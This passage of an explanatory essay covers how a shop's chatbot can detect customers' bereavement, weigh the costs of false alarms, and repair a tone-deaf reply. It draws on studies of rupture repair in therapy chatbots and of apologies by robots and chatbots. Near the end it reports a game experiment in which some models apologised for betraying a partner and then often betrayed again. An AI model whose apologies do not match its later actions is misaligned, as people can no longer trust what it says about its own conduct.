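Of the four designs, all but the setting require guessing at private feelings, and people may object to the guess even when it is right. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that people regard their chats with AI as more sensitive than their emails or social media posts. If an assistant answers the cot message with "I'm so sorry for your loss", it reveals that software has inferred something the family never shared. A classifier adds another risk because its label could stay in the customer's file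 and reach the marketing department. The shop can avoid this by using the label only for the current conversation and then deleting it.

For a small shop, an instruction that states its purpose is probably still the best choice. A classifier makes more sense for a large company with enough labelled conversations to check it for errors. Neither needs to identify every loss, as long as the reply in uncertain cases would also suit someone who hasn't lost anyone.

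### How likely a loss has to be

Suppose that 2 percent of the shop's conversations involve a recent loss. A detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 conversations:

- 200 involve a loss, of which the detector flags 180 and misses 20.
- 9,800 do not, and the detector wrongly flags 490 of them.

The detector flags 670 conversations, but only 180 of them, about 27 percent, involve a loss. Although it is fairly accurate, most of its alarms are false because far more customers have not lost anyone.

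It may still be right to drop the cheerful tone for all 670. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation involves a loss. Let *C*(miss) be the harm done by staying cheerful with a mourner, and *C*(false) the harm done by dropping the cheer for someone who has lost nobody. Staying cheerful has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss), and dropping the cheer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false). The default should yield when the first is larger:

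*p* × *C*(miss) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(false)

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*(false) / (*C*(miss) + *C*(false))

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should drop its cheerful tone when the chance that a conversation involves a loss exceeds 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 percent. Among flagged conversations, that chance is 27 percent, well above the threshold. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged conversations involve a loss, about 0.2 percent, so the assistant can stay cheerful in those.

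Offering condolences is a separate decision. A customer who has lost nobody will hardly notice that a reply is plain. But an expectant mother who returns a duplicate cot and reads "I'm so sorry for your loss" could be badly shaken. Some invented costs show how much this matters:

| Reply | Cost if someone has died | Cost if nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 12 | 0 |
| Plain | 3 | 1 |
| Condolences | 0 | 13 |

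A plain reply is 9 points better than a cheerful one if there has been a death and 1 point worse if there hasn't, which gives the 10 percent threshold again. Condolences are only 3 points better than a plain reply if there has been a death, because the plain reply was already decent, and 12 points worse if there hasn't. That threshold is 12 / (3 + 12), or 80 percent.

At 27 percent, the expected harm is about 3.2 for a cheerful reply, 1.5 for a plain one and 9.5 for condolences, so the plain reply is best. The cot message might well fall between the two thresholds. The cardigan message is far above both, since the customer has stated that their mother died. When someone has asked not to talk about a death, condolences are harmful even though the loss is certain, so no probability of a loss is high enough to justify them.

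Nobody has measured how much harm a miss or a false alarm does, but the case for a plain reply doesn't depend on the exact amounts. The detector raises 490 false alarms for every 180 losses it catches, so dropping the cheer is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The detector's flags are more likely to be right when more of the callers are bereaved. On a bank's helpline where half the callers were bereaved, about 95 percent of its flags would be right, enough to justify condolences. The 90 percent detection rate is an average, and the 20 missed conversations would probably include many where the loss was only implied. A company can't tell how many without checking a sample by hand.

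Without a detector, the shop would have to assume a 2 percent chance of a loss in every conversation. Replying plainly to everyone would then be better only if missing a loss did more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is hard to reach if replying plainly means giving up all friendliness, but much easier if it means deleting a single phrase. Hardly anyone who cancels an order would miss "Have a wonderful day!", and the shop could delete it without guessing anything about its customers.

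## Recovering after an empathic failure

Once the shop's assistant has wished a bereaved customer a wonderful day, rewording the rule won't help that customer. The assistant can only put things right in its next reply, and it can't send one unless the customer writes back.

In *SENSE-7*, 109 office workers rated the empathy of individual replies in 695 of their own conversations with AI models. Conversations with even one "poor" reply got substantially lower overall ratings, and users were less engaged in them. The poor reply may not have caused all of this, since those conversations may have had other weaknesses too.

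### Naming a rupture and repairing it

For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), Lee, Zhong and colleagues wrote 21 conversations between a mental health chatbot and a user, each about five turns long. They based them on the 3RS, the manual for coding ruptures in therapy, and built one or two kinds of rupture into each. Twenty-two clinicians and clinical trainees read seven conversations apiece. They chose a label for the rupture, described how they would respond, and then rated a repair by each of three models. The models had labelled the ruptures as well:

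| Agreement with the researchers' labels | Six broad categories | Fourteen specific markers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100% | 90.5% |
| Clinicians | 73.4% | 55.8% |

The scenarios and the correct labels came from the same manual, and the models' prompt quoted that manual's definitions. The models were therefore matching the manual's examples to its definitions, which does not show that they understand ruptures better than clinicians do. Clinicians who knew the 3RS at least moderately well agreed with the labels more often than those who hardly knew it (80.2 percent versus 63.5 percent). Years of clinical experience made no detectable difference.

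Some of the labels are also debatable. In one conversation the official label was defensiveness, but all seven clinicians who read it chose minimal response. Another clinician pointed out that a client's short answers might mean disengagement or might just be how that client talks. A model that always picks a label with confidence would miss this uncertainty. A shop's assistant faces the same problem when a customer writes "ok thanks".

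The clinicians rated the models' repairs 2.99 out of 5 on average. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, differences too small to rank the models reliably. The most common complaint was that the models moved from acknowledging the problem to solving it before the user had said much about it. Clinicians also disliked replies that presumed to know what the user felt. One said, "it just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain". Others found the replies scripted, and one compared them to a flow chart. But several thought the replies were a reasonable first step, and some noted that they did not make matters worse.

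Part of the low rating probably comes from the design. Lee and colleagues' prompt made each model pick one of the manual's ten repair strategies and write its next reply in a single sentence. The clinicians could describe as many steps as they liked, and often described several, such as validating the person, asking an open question, explaining, and then adjusting. One sentence can't do all that, so the models' replies were bound to look shallow by comparison. Nobody rated the clinicians' own repairs, which might not have scored much above 3 either. The raters apparently knew that models had written the replies, since one called them "better than expected for AI". Eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling.

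The complaints about tone and assumed feelings are harder to blame on the format, because a single sentence can easily avoid telling people how they feel. The complaint about early problem-solving matters less for a shop, because its customers came to have a problem solved.

### A simulated client with hidden feelings

A scripted conversation that stops after one repair cannot show how the other person reacts to that repair. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) similarly criticizes most earlier research for looking at single replies or overall outcomes and neglecting how emotional tension builds over several turns.

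In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the conversation continue. Their simulator, ALLY, uses language models to play both client and counsellor in a cognitive behavioural therapy session.

Before the session, ALLY uses the client's profile to identify which of a counsellor's moves might hurt, and describes a hurtful way and a safe way to make each one. One client, Marcus, enjoys films but fears that he will have to leave the cinema because he goes alone. Asking him for details hurts if the counsellor presses him after he hesitates, but not if the counsellor acknowledges that the subject may be embarrassing and lets him choose how much to describe.

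During the session, the client has a hidden alliance state. After every message from the counsellor, a model scores how much the message stung and how openly it dealt with any existing strain, each from 0 to 2. Fixed rules then update the state:

| Client's state | What the counsellor's message does | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Stings a little | Minor rupture |
| Intact | Clearly stings | Major rupture |
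| Minor rupture | Stings again | Major rupture |
| Minor rupture | Checks in briefly, makes a clear adjustment or deals with the cause | Intact |
| Major rupture | Openly addresses what happened, or changes the hurtful approach and at least checks in | Repairing |
| Repairing | Stings again | Major rupture |
| Repairing | Completes at least two turns without a sting, with the cause dealt with | Intact |

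The counsellor never has access to this state. A separate observer reads only the dialogue, up to nine exchanges at a time. Before it reports a rupture, it must quote the words that suggest strain, compare them with the client's usual manner and consider an innocent explanation. A hedge such as "I guess" does not count as a sign on its own.

If the observer reports a minor rupture, the counsellor checks in with one message. For a major one, the counsellor pauses the exercise and works through four steps: mention the shift and invite the client to talk about it, help them say what hurt, admit a specific part in causing it, and agree with them on how to continue. ALLY then records what the client asked for and revises the plan for the rest of the session.

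Chai and colleagues print one session in full. Laura, who works at a daycare centre, forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor there. When the counsellor asks which part of her job she would like to look at, she answers, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state has already changed to a minor rupture, but the observer does not detect it. The counsellor asks what good planning would look like, and she replies, "I don't know. Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway."

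This time the observer reports a major rupture. The counsellor remarks that Laura has stepped back and asks how the question felt to her. Laura explains that they had moved from how hard she is on herself to how she could do her job better. The counsellor admits steering the conversation there and offers three ways of continuing. Laura chooses to go back slowly over the day of the film, and asks the counsellor to check with her before steering her anywhere else. ALLY stores that request and rewrites the session's next four goals.

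Over 228 sessions, the observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two of the counsellor's turns. It raised only 29 false alarms in 5,635 checks outside ruptures. The counsellor resolved 55 of 57 major ruptures, a total that is apparently lower because two of the 59 were relapses during a repair. Clients objected to how the counsellor did something in 75 recorded requests and to the activity itself in 17, so ALLY had to replace the whole technique in only seven sessions. The customer with the cardigan would presumably object to the manner too, since they did want the order cancelled.

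Chai and colleagues also switched the repair steps off for 100 of the clients. Quality on a standard 0-to-6 scale for cognitive therapy fell from 4.84 to 4.22, and interpersonal skill fell from 3.83 to 3.41 out of 5. Switching off only the plan revision lowered the scores less, to 4.66 and 3.76. All the scores came from GPT-6 Luna, the same model that ALLY's agents run on.

As an outside check, twenty licensed therapists rated 20 episodes on five-point scales, with five therapists rating each episode. The average ratings were 3.72 for the realism of the ruptures, 3.54 for the counsellor's replies during the repair and 3.52 for the repair plans. Just over half of the ratings for the counsellor's replies were 4 or 5. These averages are higher than the 2.99 in Lee and colleagues' study, but the two groups answered different questions about different material, so the gap does not show that ALLY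 repairs ruptures better.

### Why simulated clients flatter the counsellor

ALLY's clients are easier to read than real people. The simulator assigns each client behaviour that shows strain from a short list based on the 3RS, and the observer's instructions contain the same list. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that real clients may hide their feelings better, and they warn against applying the detection rates to real counselling. The teenager who masked her feelings until she left therapy would have been much harder to read.

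The simulated clients are also easier to win back than real people. After a major rupture, the client is instructed to withhold useful answers until the counsellor openly addresses what happened, and then to explain bit by bit what hurt. A counsellor who follows the four steps therefore does exactly what the client is instructed to wait for. A rupture counts as "resolved" when the simulator's conditions are met, but a person might accept the apology and still feel hurt.

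The test without repair has the same problem. Clients who receive no repair are instructed to keep withholding answers, so the session is bound to look worse. Repairing ruptures is also one of the eight parts of the interpersonal score. The test shows that the repair steps work inside the simulator, but it can't show how much they would help a person.

ALLY's scoring also gives a counsellor no credit for repair for a reply that only shows warmth, slows down or expresses empathy about the client's problem. A general apology does not count as naming what hurt, and validating the client earns no credit if the counsellor then goes straight back to the task while the client is still hurt. This may be a sound clinical standard, and it guards against a model that answers every complaint with soothing phrases. But because this rule is built into the scoring, ALLY's results are not evidence that warmth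 alone fails. Warmth might be enough in the shop, where the first reply lacked a sentence of sympathy.

ALLY is also lenient about repeated mistakes. Once the counsellor has fully dealt with a major rupture, the same kind of remark can no longer hurt that client for the rest of the session. The idea is that a good repair teaches the client that the counsellor is safe. Experiments with robots suggest that people can instead become less forgiving. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews some of these experiments, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate.

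### Apologies and trust

The robot experiments at least measured people's trust before and after an apology. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered materials to people and then failed at the task. Average trust dropped by 19.5 points to 57.0. After the robot apologised and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss. When the robot failed in a second task, the same kind of apology recovered 38 percent. An apology seems to restore some of the lost trust, but far from all of it, and some of that recovery might have happened without one.

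The content of the apology also matters. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a detailed explanation of a robot's failure restored more trust than a generic acknowledgement, and explanations worked better still with an apology. In another, a robot that made a promise after a failure and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing about its failure.

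Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested apologies by chatbots. Their 162 participants read about Alice, a fictional user who catches a chatbot in one of three mistakes: it gets the time of a booking wrong, invents a reference, or suggests nursing and teaching when she has said she likes problem-solving. For each mistake, the participants compared three apologies in pairs:

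- A **rote** apology said only "I'm sorry" before correcting the mistake.
- An **explanatory** apology added how the mistake had come about.
- An **empathic** apology added how the mistake might have affected her.

Overall, participants liked the explanatory apology best and the rote one least. But when the chatbot had stereotyped Alice, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one was not clearly preferred to a bare "I'm sorry". In its explanation, the chatbot blamed biases in its training data, and some participants took that as an excuse. For the invented reference, none of the apologies was a clear favourite.

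The stereotyping case is the closest to the cardigan message, because in both the reply went wrong in how it treated the person. The shop's assistant should therefore briefly mention what it overlooked, without bringing up its instructions. Superfluous information was the most common reason for rejecting each of the two longer apologies, and 61 percent of the people who chose a rote apology valued it for being short and direct.

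These preferences concern an imaginary user's problems and do not measure restored trust. Alice thanked the chatbot after every apology, and the chatbot's correction always worked. None of these experiments involved a bereaved person, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues tested a repair on the person who had been hurt. The repairs below are therefore informed guesses about what would suit the shop's customer.

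### After an angry reply

Suppose the customer answers the cheerful message with "Did you even read what I said? My mum DIED."

This customer has helped the assistant by saying what went wrong, but a model may still not correct the mistake at the first attempt. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five models respond when a user signals that an answer was wrong, and found that each became unreliable in its own way after the first turn. In one example, DeepSeek recognised that there was a problem but gave another wrong answer, and corrected itself only after the user objected again.

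A good reply to the customer might be, "You told me your mum had died, and I answered as if this were any other order. I'm sorry. I've cancelled the cardigan, and you don't need to do anything else. If there are other orders to cancel, or you'd rather deal with a person, just tell me."

The first sentence answers the customer's question by naming the misstep and showing what the assistant should have understood from the message. The two-word apology is for the assistant's own reply, whereas "I'm sorry you're upset" would have made the customer's reaction the problem. The reply also doesn't tell the customer that they must be heartbroken, which was one of the habits that the clinicians in Lee et al. disliked.

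The last sentence leaves the next step to the customer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites an earlier experiment which found that offering people options was among the most helpful ways for a chatbot to recover from a breakdown. The options here are practical, and the customer can decline both without being rude. The assistant should offer to connect the customer with a person only if the shop has someone available.

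If the customer then writes, "There's a pair of slippers as well", the assistant might reply, "I've cancelled the slippers too. You should get both refunds by Thursday." It doesn't apologise again, repeat its condolences or add "Happy to help!" The customer has gone back to the chore, so the assistant helps with it in the same quiet tone.

The customer may also stay angry and write, "Sorry doesn't really cover it." A longer apology probably wouldn't help. The assistant can accept the criticism without asking for forgiveness by replying, "That's fair. I can pass you to someone on our team, or leave it here."

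### After "never mind"

In the other version, the customer answers the cheerful message with "never mind" and nothing else.

That could mean the customer is hurt, has simply finished, or has even decided to keep the cardigan. ALLY's observer would look for a change from the client's usual manner, but the shop's assistant has only one earlier message for comparison.

The assistant can find its mistake in its own last reply, which ignored the death the customer had mentioned. It does not need to work out the customer's mood or what "never mind" means. It could write, "I'm sorry, I should have said something about your mum. I've cancelled the cardigan, but if you'd like to keep it, I can put the order back. Otherwise there's nothing more you need to do."

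This reply mentions the misstep more briefly than the reply to the angry customer does, because this customer has not asked for an explanation. The offer to restore the order addresses the practical meaning of "never mind". It also gives the customer a real choice, since some people would want to keep the last present they bought for their mother.

ALLY's counsellor asked Laura how the question had felt to her. That was reasonable in a therapy session, but the assistant should skip this step here because it would make the customer explain their hurt feelings to a shop. The repair may also be more convincing if the assistant speaks up before the customer complains. One clinician in Lee and colleagues' study said that when a user has to point out that a reply wasn't genuine, the chatbot seems to be "trying to frantically repair".

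The same check works when the customer writes "ok thanks", which reveals even less about how they feel. "You're welcome, and I'm sorry about your mum" would be enough. It supplies the missing sympathy without suggesting that the customer was secretly offended.

When a customer gives a short answer such as "never mind", the model should reread the customer's messages and its own replies, and apologise only if a reply warranted it. Most customers who write "never mind" have not mentioned a death, and an assistant that apologised to all of them would be tiresome.

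### Ways to make it worse

A second bad reply may hurt more than the first, because by then the customer has objected or pulled away. These replies would all be easy for a model to write:

| Mistake | What the assistant might write | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grovelling | "I am so deeply sorry. That was unforgivable, and I feel terrible about it." | The apology is now about the assistant, and the customer may feel obliged to reassure it. |
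| Justifying the cheer | "I always try to stay positive so that every customer has a great experience!" | It defends the rule that caused the hurt. |
| Renewed cheer | "Thanks so much for your feedback! We're always learning!" | It repeats the original mistake. |
| Promising | "I promise this will never happen again." | The assistant may break the promise in its next message. |

The instructions for ALLY's counsellor rule out the first two. The counsellor must take responsibility for one specific thing, without justifying the earlier move or repeating the apology. Ashktorab and colleagues' results support this only in part. About 12 percent of the people who rejected an explanatory apology thought it made excuses or shifted the blame, but fewer than 3 percent of those who rejected an empathic one called it grovelling. However, the experiment's empathic apologies were only a sentence or two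 long and much milder than the one in the table.

Justifying the cheer is the closest of these to what the therapists did in the strained sessions of the 1996 depression study, where they answered objections by explaining their method again. But if a customer asks for an explanation, such as "Why would you say that?", they should get an honest answer that admits the cause without presenting it as a good reason. The reply could be, "I'm set up to sound upbeat, and I should have dropped that when you told me about your mum."

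Renewed cheer is the likeliest mistake, since the shop's rule covers replies to complaints too.

### When the user leaves or the old tone returns

The shop's assistant can repair a failure only if the customer is still there. It normally writes only when somebody writes to it, so a customer who closes the window gets no apology. ALLY's clients, by contrast, can't leave in protest. ALLY's rules also require at least three good turns from the counsellor before a major rupture counts as resolved, and few customers would stay that long with a shop's assistant.

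The shop may not notice the failure, because its records will show a cancelled order, a refund and a short conversation, which looks like good service. To find these failures, staff would have to search the transcripts for customers who mentioned a death and read the assistant's replies. They could then send a brief apology under their own name, though some customers would rather not hear from the shop again.

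If the customer does stay, the old tone may come back. A language model bases each reply on the system prompt and the conversation so far. After the repair, the conversation contains an apology, but the system prompt still contains the rule "always be positive", so the model may take its tone from the apology in one reply and from the rule in the next.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, found that an apology can be a poor guide to what a model does next. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round had ended and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. In a separate prompt, they then asked for its next move. When a model had betrayed a cooperative partner and apologised, it cooperated in the next round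 at these rates:

| Model | Cooperated after apologising |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% |

After rounds in which the players betrayed each other, Mistral cooperated about 49 percent of the time when it had apologised and 94 percent when it had not. The models chose when to apologise, so the apologies did not necessarily cause the difference, and a move in a game is very different from the tone of a message. Still, these results are a reason to check what a model writes after its apology.

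The simplest way for the shop to make a relapse less likely is to remove "always" and add a line such as "Once you have dropped the cheerful tone, don't return to it unless the customer does." The software could also add a note to the instructions for the rest of that conversation: "This customer's mother has died. Stay plain and kind, and don't bring it up again." ALLY similarly records what a client asked for and gives the counsellor that record before every later message. The shop should delete the note when the conversation ends, for the same privacy reasons that apply to a classifier's label.

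A test of the shop's assistant should therefore continue after the apology. Testers could make two or three ordinary requests, about slippers or delivery times, and count how often the assistant returns to its cheerful tone. They should also check the automatic messages, because even if the assistant handles the whole conversation decently, the shop's software may then send the customer a survey that begins, "Hi there! How did we do today?"
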